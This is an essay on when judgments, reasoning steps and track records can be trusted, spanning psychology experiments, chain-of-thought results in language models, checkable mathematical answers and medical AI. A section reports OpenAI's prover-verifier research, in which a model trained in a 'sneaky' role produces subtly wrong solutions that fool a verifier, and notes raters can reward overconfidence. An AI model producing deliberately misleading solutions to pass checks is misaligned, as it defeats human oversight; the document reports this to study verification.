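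Clinicians seem to be better at ranking patients by risk than at estimating the risk as a percentage. In the medical review, they ranked patients about as well as the models did, but the models' percentages were more accurate in all four studies that compared calibration. Other people can correct this kind of error fairly easily. If a doctor's records show that their "95% sure" judgments were right 80% of the time, a colleague can read "95% sure" as 80%.

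Klein has mostly studied people who know their limits relatively well. Weather forecasters, structural engineers and logistics specialists often refuse to give opinions outside their own area. They work with standard methods, get clear feedback and suffer directly for their mistakes. Knowing when one may be wrong is apparently also a skill, which people learn under much the same conditions as good judgment. People in jobs without good feedback are likely to lack both, so asking how sure they are adds little. Records of past cases and facts about the job are better evidence of whether their judgments are right.

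### Which conditions carry over to a trained AI system

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their first condition applies to anything that learns from examples. If public information doesn't predict share prices, no neural network can learn to predict them from it. Like formulas, though, networks can still do better than people when cues are weak but real. The networks that can tell men's retinas from women's use cues that doctors had never noticed, though doctors had never had a reason to practise the task.

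For a model, training is the equivalent of practice with feedback. The transformer that learned chess from Stockfish had ideal feedback, because Stockfish scored every available move and was very rarely wrong. Many language models also learn from people's ratings of their answers, and this feedback can be wicked in Hogarth's sense. If raters prefer answers that sound certain, a model will learn to sound certain, and its ratings will rise whether or not it is right more often.

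Fatigue and mood can make people judge the same case differently. They don't affect a network with fixed weights, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can still give different answers to the same question.

Experience is a much weaker sign of skill in a machine than in a person. A hospital can guess fairly well what a nurse with twenty years on a ward will recognise, because people who do the same job tend to pick up similar cues. A network trained on the same patients may rely on something no nurse would use, such as a mark left by one ward's equipment, so developers have to test it in new conditions to learn how it will perform elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein say that relying on any algorithm requires, among other things, that conditions be unlikely to change. They also want people to monitor for such changes, but they cite evidence that operators become less vigilant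 once an algorithm is in charge.

A model also has no career to lose, so any caution in its answers has to come from its training rather than from the personal risk that seems to keep engineers modest. But its calibration is far easier to measure than a person's. A developer can test a model on a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon, while a doctor may need years to accumulate a thousand diagnoses with known outcomes.

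## Does having to state the steps improve the answer?

People often ask for reasons when someone has no track record. Having to give reasons may improve an answer, because the person may notice a mistake on reconsidering, but it may also make the answer worse if the person drops a good judgment for one that is easier to defend. Psychologists have found both effects in people, and AI researchers have found both in language models.

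### Describing a face

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a photo line-up than those who did an unrelated writing task. Psychologists call this verbal overshadowing. Later studies suggested an effect of about 12 points, but most had few participants and they used different methods.

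*Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories with the original video. People watched the robbery for 44 seconds, then spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. After a 20-minute crossword, they looked at eight faces and either chose one or said that the robber wasn't there. The organisers had mistakenly put the crossword after the description. In the 1990 experiment they meant to copy, the unrelated task came first. After one laboratory noticed, 22 of the laboratories ran the experiment again in the right order.

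| When people described the robber | Laboratories | Change in correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 31 | −4.0 points |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the line-up | 22 | −16.3 points |

All 22 laboratories in the second round found that describing the robber made participants worse at identifying him, so the effect is real. Its importance to the police is less clear, because changing the order of the tasks changed both the delay before the description and the delay between the description and the line-up. Most real witnesses will be affected if the harm comes from waiting before giving the description, but few will be if it comes from seeing the line-up straight afterwards.

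Describing the robber may also have made people more cautious without damaging their memory. When people who had described him were wrong, they were less likely than the others to accuse an innocent person and more likely to say that the robber wasn't there. He was in every line-up, so caution could only lower their scores. If the police in a real case had the wrong suspect, the same caution would protect that suspect.

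### Reasons for liking a jam

In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others gave reasons for an unrelated choice. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated at 0.55 with the rankings of trained tasters, compared with 0.11 for students who had.

A likely explanation is that people who look for reasons find ones easy to put into words, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jam by those. The art dealer with ten small cues would make a similar mistake by relying only on the three easiest to name, and would probably pass a forgery as genuine.

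The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks think people have made too much of this study. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, they point out that most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so the students may have mixed up the tastes or forgotten them. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to settle the question. The researchers also treated the experts' ranking as the right answer. A student who prefers a jam that experts dislike has unusual taste, but hasn't made a factual error like a witness who picks the wrong man.

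### The rise and fall of unconscious thought

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the bolder claim that people choose better between complicated options if they stop thinking about them for a while. According to his unconscious thought theory, this is because the unconscious mind can weigh far more information than the conscious mind. In one early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after being distracted with anagrams, compared with 25% after thinking about the cars, which was no better than picking at random.

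Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tested the theory on 399 students under the conditions its defenders had said would make the effect strongest. The students read 48 statements about four cars or four flats, for 2.5 seconds each. The best option had nine good features out of twelve and the worst had three. Each student made one choice after thinking and another after a word-search puzzle. They chose the best option 58.2% of the time after thinking and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be chance. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also found that the earlier positive results came only from small studies. Research on doctors gives the theory little support, since *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) describes the published results on medical decisions as inconsistent.

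The experiment doesn't show that thinking helps either. The students had to think about 48 statements they could no longer see, and those who could stop when they liked took only 23 seconds on average. Benjamin Franklin, by contrast, recommended listing the arguments for and against a hard decision on paper over several days.

### When explaining helps people

Ericsson and Simon had predicted that thinking aloud would not affect how well people did a task, but that having to explain themselves would. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, checked this against 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. Describing or explaining their thoughts made people do better than those who worked in silence. Thinking aloud, describing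 and explaining all tended to slow people down.

Ericsson was testing his own theory, but the theory did not depend on the finding that explaining improved performance. Thinking aloud may sometimes affect performance too. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that it raised older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes.

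Explaining can help on average and still hurt in particular cases. Joseph Williams, Tania Lombrozo and others found that people who try to explain what they see are better at discovering broad, simple patterns. When the patterns had exceptions, trying to explain them made people learn more slowly and make more mistakes, because they kept looking for a rule that covered everything.

### Steps that someone can correct

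Once steps are in writing, the reasoner or somebody else can find the one that is wrong. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and a checker finds and corrects a share $c$ of the mistakes. If mistakes are independent and any remaining one spoils the answer, the chance of a right answer is

$$(1 - 0.02\,(1 - c))^{20}$$

Without a checker, this is 67%. A checker who catches half the mistakes raises it to 82%, and one who catches nine in ten raises it to 96%. No checker can catch mistakes in steps that stay in the reasoner's head.

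When people argue with each other, they can do more than catch careless mistakes. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards could break the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. Most choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

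In a small 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each member has a 9% chance of solving it alone, about 40% of such groups will contain someone who can. Even if that person always persuaded the others, this would not explain why 75% of groups succeeded. Some groups probably put the answer together from their members' partial insights.

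The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that the function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. In their view, people working alone mostly look for arguments that support what they already think, but they judge other people's arguments fairly well. That would explain why discussion helps so much with Wason's cards, where one person can explain another's mistake in a sentence. Their theory gives less reason to expect discussion to improve anyone's memory of a face.

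### Where written steps help language models

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 papers on chain of thought and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The large gains from writing out the reasoning were in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Much of the gain came from carrying out symbolic steps correctly, and a program built to carry them out did better still.

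*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) shows how large the difference can be in small models. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two such models answered correctly.

| Test | Qwen-7B, at once | Qwen-7B, with written steps | Llama-8B, at once | Llama-8B, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 23.1 | 91.1 | 13.8 | 73.6 |
| Harder mathematics problems | 16.8 | 84.3 | 4.7 | 63.3 |
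| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| School science questions | 90.5 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| Short programs | 74.4 | 45.7 | 51.8 | 61.0 |

Because a forward pass has a limited number of steps, the researchers expected writing to help with long calculations and to hurt where a single pass is enough. Writing did help with long calculations, but on the exam and science questions it made little difference or helped slightly instead of hurting. Programming followed neither pattern, since one model lost almost 29 points and a third model, not in the table, gained 23.

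Such comparisons may understate what writing contributes, because models often reason in writing even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. In their own tests, they prevented it by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping the model 16 tokens later. On a set of mathematics problems, chain of thought raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, by 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points compared with preventing it from reasoning in writing.

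The correction also matters outside mathematics. On a set of logic and language tasks, it roughly doubled Qwen4-Max's gain, from 8.0 to 16.2 points. But Ariel and colleagues found that chain of thought added little for the typical model on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, so the broad pattern Sprague's team found probably still holds.

### Tasks where thinking hurts both

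In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology to find tasks where chain of thought does harm. They gave language models versions of six tasks on which verbal thinking had made people perform worse. Chain of thought made the models perform clearly worse on three of them.

The first task used an artificial grammar, as in Reber's experiments. The models saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first, and guessing would give 50%. Most of the other models also got worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. The study's most striking figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is less reliable because OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before answering, so the researchers had to compare it with a different model, GPT-4o.

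In the second task, models saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures. All six models did worse with chain of thought, although one model's drop could have been due to chance. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2%. The researchers had matched all the candidates on race, gender, age group, eye colour, and the length, colour and type of hair, so writing down these obvious features could not help a model tell the candidates apart.

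In the third task, the models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to get all ten right when it answered immediately, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. After 15 rounds of reasoning, it was still getting only about eight right, the same score the imperfect rule would give. When the researchers firmly told the models to match licence plates, reasoning no longer hurt their performance.

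The other three tasks gave mixed results. Writing out its steps helped GPT-4o spot contradictions, raising its accuracy on one set of statements from 53.2% to 93.9%. This was probably because it had learned formal logic from its training text, whereas the people in the original study had no training in logic. Writing out the steps made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting cups of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement.

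The last task was Dijksterhuis's choice between flats, where reasoning mostly helped the models. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning harms people on this task but not models because people have to remember the flats' features, while models can reread them. But the large replication found no harm to people, so there may be no difference to explain.

Psychology was still a good guide to where models do worse when they write out their steps. The researchers drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought, and none showed an average drop in performance as large as the one in their own tests.

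Losing a quick association can also improve an answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that written reasoning reduced models' implicit social bias by up to 91% in some settings. The researchers asked whether this bias depends on the same kind of pattern learning as learning artificial grammars does, but found important limits to that explanation.

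### Models that reason without being told to

Liu's team mostly tested models that were prompted to reason. Developers now train many models to reason by default, and users can no longer switch reasoning off in the leading models of three companies. This training might teach a model when to stop reasoning, but the evidence so far is mixed.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. This drop doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, since models write more when a problem is hard. Limiting the length provides stronger evidence. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or want. Longer reasoning was associated with failure, and limiting its length reduced the problem. The models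 also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a justification, much as people do when they defend an answer they already have.

Researchers disagree about why long reasoning fails. One explanation is that every extra step adds a chance of error, as in the 20-step calculation, so a more capable model should do best with fewer steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) instead attributes the failures to a limit on how much earlier text a model can attend to.

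The effect also varies with the question and the model. In *BrainBench* (2026), extra reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker meant, since models could reconsider an overly literal reading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on tasks involving individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B.

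*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), by contrast, found little evidence that reasoning made Qwen3 models less accurate, though it did make users wait. The comparison may make reasoning look somewhat better than it is, because training these models to reason may have weakened their immediate answers. With reasoning off, they did worse on numerical questions than the previous generation.

### What words can carry

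*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) observes that researchers have collected many examples of reasoning helping and hurting, but have no principled account of which feature of a task determines the result. The examples suggest that writing helps when a problem breaks into steps and words or symbols can record everything each step needs from the one before. In long multiplication, for example, each line contains all that the next line needs. A description such as "brown hair and a square jaw" leaves out most of what distinguishes one face from another, so anyone who relies on it is using less information than they had before. In the 1990 research, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler found no overshadowing when people had to recognise a spoken statement, which words can record completely.

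We can test whether words capture what a task requires by giving what was written to someone who hasn't seen the original and checking whether they can do the task. A stranger can finish a half-done multiplication from the page, but may not be able to pick out the robber from a witness's description. Without an independent test like this, the account would be circular, because the only sign that words were inadequate would be that writing made the answer worse.

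The test doesn't predict every result. Anyone can check for a palindrome by writing out the word letter by letter, yet reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at this. The models were already close to perfect on several of the letter tasks, so writing could help them little and gave them new chances to make mistakes. The licence plates were also easy to put into words, but GPT-4o went wrong because, left to itself, it wrote about a general rule instead. People make much the same mistake when they have to explain exceptions.

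The order and timing of the questions can limit the damage. A radiologist who records a first impression before describing the image still has that impression if the description leaves something out. A developer can compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning, using questions with known answers, to see which are more accurate. The 2014 results suggest taking a witness's description as soon as possible after the crime and leaving some time before the line-up, although the police may have no choice about either.

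## If an answer can be checked, does it matter how it was reached?

On 31 October 1903, at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in New York, Frank Cole presented the two factors of a 21-digit number:

$$2^{67} - 1 = 147{,}573{,}952{,}589{,}676{,}412{,}927 = 193{,}707{,}721 \times 761{,}838{,}257{,}287$$

Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm Cole's factorization with 108 single-digit multiplications and some careful addition. The result would be just as certain however he had found the factors.

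The famous version of the event comes from the mathematician Eric Temple Bell. He wrote in 1951 that Cole silently worked out both sides on the board and sat down to vigorous applause, and that Cole later said the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, warns that historians tend to distrust Bell. The society's *Bulletin* does not mention applause, and only Bell seems to have reported the Sundays. shreevatsa, in *How Cole factored 2^67*, points out that Édouard Lucas had already announced that the number has factors, though without finding them. Bell's story can leave the impression that Cole was the first to show this.

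Cole did explain his method in print. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, first worked out that any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 when divided by 1608. With this and similar rules he sifted the numbers up to sixteen million and found nothing. The smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that. He then looked for two squares that differ by the number he wanted to factor. If $s$ is half the sum of two factors and $d$ is half their difference, the factors are $s + d$ and $s - d$, and their product is

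$$(s + d)(s - d) = s^2 - d^2$$

More rules of the same kind led him to try values of $s$ of the form $1{,}323{,}536{,}760\,k + 1{,}160{,}932{,}384$, and $k = 287$ worked.

shreevatsa went through the paper line by line and found that one of its general claims is false on the most natural reading, though a later mathematician's clarification seems to rescue it. This would be a serious problem if people had to rely on Cole's argument. But the multiplication comes out right, so they can believe the result without settling what he meant.

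### Why checking is easier than finding

Checking a proposed factor takes one division, but finding one may require trying a huge number of candidates. Even with Cole's rule about 1608, about 241,000 candidates remain up to the smaller factor.

If two factors have twice as many digits, multiplying them by hand takes about four times as much work, but finding them from their product becomes vastly harder. According to Pomerance, who invented one of the leading factoring methods, people could barely factor difficult 20-digit numbers in 1970. In 1994 they factored a 129-digit number that, by a 1977 estimate, was expected to take 40 quadrillion years. A person could check the answer by hand with about 4,000 single-digit multiplications.

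Some claims can't be checked so easily. Nobody can show that a number is prime by writing down its factors. When Paul Seelhoff announced in 1886 that $2^{61} - 1$ is prime, another mathematician needed 54 hours of calculation to confirm it. Cole later called Seelhoff's proof "hardly satisfactory" and confirmed the result again by his own calculation. Many other mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so calculation can't confirm them case by case. Mathematicians then need a proof, and they have to check its written steps, but how the author thought of those steps doesn't matter.

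### Ramanujan's formulas

In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. His letter contained about a hundred results and almost no proofs. Hardy already knew some of them and managed to prove others. He could not prove a few others, but he thought they had to be true because nobody could have had the imagination to invent them. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan worked by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction" and could not give a coherent account of how he reached his results.

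Hardy was impressed, but he still wanted proofs. He brought Ramanujan to Cambridge, and they found that some of the results were false, including several about prime numbers. Trying out examples would not always have exposed such mistakes. A standard formula for the number of primes below a given number is slightly too high in every large case anyone has calculated. Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low. Mathematicians think this first happens near $10^{316}$, which is far too large for anyone to check by counting primes.

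One of the false statements led Hardy and Ramanujan to a formula for the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum of smaller ones. For 200, the first eight terms of their formula gave 3,972,999,029,388.004. Percy MacMahon used a slower method to calculate the exact number, 3,972,999,029,388.

Ramanujan died in 1920 and left notebooks with thousands more results. Bruce Berndt and other mathematicians spent decades proving them and found that the great majority were right. Ramanujan's record was a good reason to spend months on one of his formulas, but mathematicians had to work out proofs to learn which formulas were wrong. The proofs served this purpose even though many of them probably bear little resemblance to how he found the formulas.

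### A counterexample found with AI

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as a rule that turns three numbers into three others. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, two inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture was that in this case no two inputs at all give the same output, so the map can always be undone.

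In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that this is false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found a counterexample with the company's model Fable 5. Terence Tao sets it out on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the three inputs written as $x$, $y$ and $z$, the three outputs are

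$$\begin{aligned} &(1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ &y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ &2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{aligned}$$

The check has two parts. A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Substitution then shows that three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the last line for the second input comes to 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

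Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 terms besides the constant one, and all of them have to vanish. (Tao's post gives 1,299, an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the counterexample.) Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. We can be sure the conjecture is false without knowing how Fable came up with the map or believing any explanation it might give.

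### What a proof-checking program certifies

Mathematicians also verified the counterexample with proof-checking programs. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used one called Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and others used one called Lean on the day of the announcement. Such programs are more useful for long proofs. A single example can refute a general claim but can't prove one. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, with a version in Lean, that its models had found of one such claim, the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus.

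These programs work roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the theorem and its definitions in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof in the same language.
3. The program tests each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

If a proof passes a proof-checking program, the formal theorem follows from the axioms, unless the program has a bug or someone has slipped in an extra assumption. This is true even if the proof's author was careless or dishonest, or was a machine that cannot explain itself.

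The program doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what people wanted to prove. The Jacobian conjecture, for instance, concerns ordinary numbers. Suppose someone forgot to specify this, so that the formal version also covered arithmetic modulo 3, where each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 3. The polynomial $x - x^3$ would then be a counterexample. Its derivative is $1 - 3x^2$, which equals 1 because 3 is the same as 0, but the polynomial turns 0, 1 and 2 all into 0. The program would correctly accept this disproof of the formal version, which would have no bearing on the real conjecture.

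Someone who knows the subject therefore still has to read the theorem and the definitions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading only them saves a lot of work, but a mistake in them can make a valid proof worthless.

### Checked but not understood

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They saw solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Other mathematicians had made the same point that June in connection with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). Harris, who helped write the declaration, describes expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics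 in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, making a similar point.

The Jacobian counterexample illustrates their worry well, because it proved the conjecture false without giving any idea why. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen could explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. The counterexample also left the conjecture open for maps with two variables. Understanding why the conjecture fails with three might give a better idea of what to expect with two.

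However, a checked answer can also help people understand a problem, because they no longer have to wonder which side is true. A day after the announcement, Tao posted an explanation that used only fairly simple algebra. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. If a cubic polynomial is the product of three different linear factors $A$, $B$ and $C$, it can come from $A$ times $BC$, $B$ times $AC$ or $C$ times $AB$, so three inputs can give the same output. The construction also keeps the linear polynomial's root apart from the quadratic's, so a small change can't mix them up, and inputs close together give different outputs. The possible pairs of polynomials, suitably restricted, form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, which still looks like a miracle to Tao. He can confirm this by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation.

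This formula was three lines long, and many experts wanted to understand it. A long proof may go unexplained for much longer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, and decades later mathematicians still had no proof short enough to check by hand. If AI systems produce such proofs faster than people can digest them, mathematicians may know many more truths but understand a smaller share of them. That would be a loss to mathematics, but not a reason to doubt the results.

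### When a check can miss mistakes

Multiplication is an unusually good check because a wrong answer has almost no chance of passing it. With a weaker check, it matters more how good the method behind the answer was. Suppose a method gives the right answer with probability $p$. Right answers always pass the check, and wrong ones pass with probability $e$. Then the chance that an answer is right, given that it has passed, is

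$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e}$$

| Answers right before the check | Wrong answers that pass | Answers right among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% |

The method used to reach answers can also affect how many wrong ones pass a check. Someone who skims a page of algebra will miss some honest mistakes, and probably many more if the writer has learned to make mistakes look right.

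In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied this problem using school mathematics. They first rewarded a language model only for right answers. The model got more problems right, but it began solving each one in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct were slower and less accurate with these solutions than with those from before the training.

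The researchers then tried training the model against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The larger model trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and start another round.

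Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before this training, and more of them were right. The main experiment used 75 people and nearly 16,000 judgments, so the improvement is fairly well established for problems of this kind. But the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training for right answers alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

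The sneaky solutions became subtler. In one, three rooms with a total of 1,150 square feet need painting, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons when three are enough. Every step after the division follows correctly. People seemed to find later sneaky solutions harder to catch, but this comes from a flawed pilot study of ten people, who saw the rounds in order and may have become tired or more practised.

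When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for convincing the verifier, its accuracy could fall below 20%. Their method avoids this by also rewarding correctness, so it needs training problems with known answers. It also needs reasoning that people can put into words, and the researchers say it would be hard to use for tasks such as recognising a face.

Later work suggests that much of the legibility tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model to solve problems and another, the "translator", to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. They penalised the translator for convincing the verifier when the solver was wrong. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. The researchers used small, older models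 and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

A translated solution justifies the answer but doesn't show how the solver reached it. A reader could not use it to discover that the solver had relied on a shortcut or had a hidden aim. But if every line of the translation is correct and the last line answers the question, the reader has good reason to accept that answer.

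People can sometimes check an answer without reading a full solution. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a person who tests parts of an AI system's claim. One of their examples is a product of two large tables of numbers. Instead of redoing the multiplication, a person can run a much shorter test with random numbers, which exposes a wrong result at least half the time. The chance that a wrong result passes five such tests is at most 1 in 32, and the chance that it passes 20 is at most 1 in a million. This holds even if the system is trying to deceive, as long as it has to commit to its result before it sees the random numbers.

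More tests are not always better, though, because people make mistakes. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a correct result in each test, and one failure is enough to reject the claim. Five tests will then reject a correct result about 10% of the time, and 20 tests about 33%. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep the rates of wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted results low enough. Their simulations used a second AI model in place of a person, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes. The approach also requires a claim that someone can test before relying on it, unlike a fire commander's feeling that a floor is about to collapse.

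## Is a good track record enough when the answer cannot be checked?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure still why lithium steadies moods. A doctor can't confirm in advance that either drug will help a particular patient, so has to rely on what happened to earlier patients, ideally in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets the drug.

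The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that people should judge medical AI in much the same way. Ratti and Zuchowski develop his argument in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026). Drug research and machine learning both find associations, such as the one between taking a pill and getting better, and can do so without a theory of why they hold. In both cases, much of what happens between input and result is hidden. Medicine has never removed these difficulties, but trials keep the risks manageable.

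A drug trial, though, shows only that a certain dose helps certain patients with a certain condition, and the evidence gets weaker the further a doctor departs from those limits. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to state similar limits for AI systems, covering the training data, the equipment and who is competent to use the systems. A hospital could then compare its own circumstances with those that produced the system's track record.

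### A reliable process that nobody can follow

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a similar position, which they call computational reliabilism. No person could follow every step of a large computer simulation, even with the whole program to hand. If people had to check the steps before believing the result, they could never believe a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They also expect people to have grounds for calling it reliable, and they describe four:

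1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness. Different models give the same result. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one built from individual people and the other from regional populations, agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak.
3. A history of success and failure with the methods used to build the program.
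4. Expert knowledge. Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether the results fall within a sensible range.

Counting right and wrong answers is one form of validation, so on this view a good record is important evidence but not the only kind. The other kinds matter most when the record is short. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems if they share a false assumption, since they may all make the same mistake.

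Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medical AI, but they warn that a reliable result justifies believing it, not yet acting on it. Suppose a system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors might both believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, yet one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The system's record of correct predictions can't settle which of them is right.

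### What 3,000 right answers prove

An answer that nobody can check today may be checkable later. A biopsy can show whether a scan-reading system was right, and enough of these results make a record. Suppose such a system was right in all of its first 3,000 cases. If its true error rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect run is

$$(1-p)^{3000}$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, and at higher rates it is smaller. Statisticians would therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, meaning that a system with a higher rate would make at least one mistake in at least 95% of such tests. For $n$ cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly $3/n$.

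| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A perfect record over 3,000 cases is strong evidence, but it is still consistent with an error rate just under 0.1%, which would mean almost 1,000 mistakes in a million patients. The evidence is much weaker for small groups of patients. If only 30 of the 3,000 had asthma, their results alone would be consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% in that group.

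The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 test cases were picked at random from the same population as future cases. It doesn't apply to patients at a different hospital, or to patients at the same hospital after doctors change how they treat them.

### Accurate predictions and dangerous advice

In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana and other researchers trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Such predictions could help hospitals decide whom to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate system produced readable rules, and the researchers were alarmed to find one that said patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

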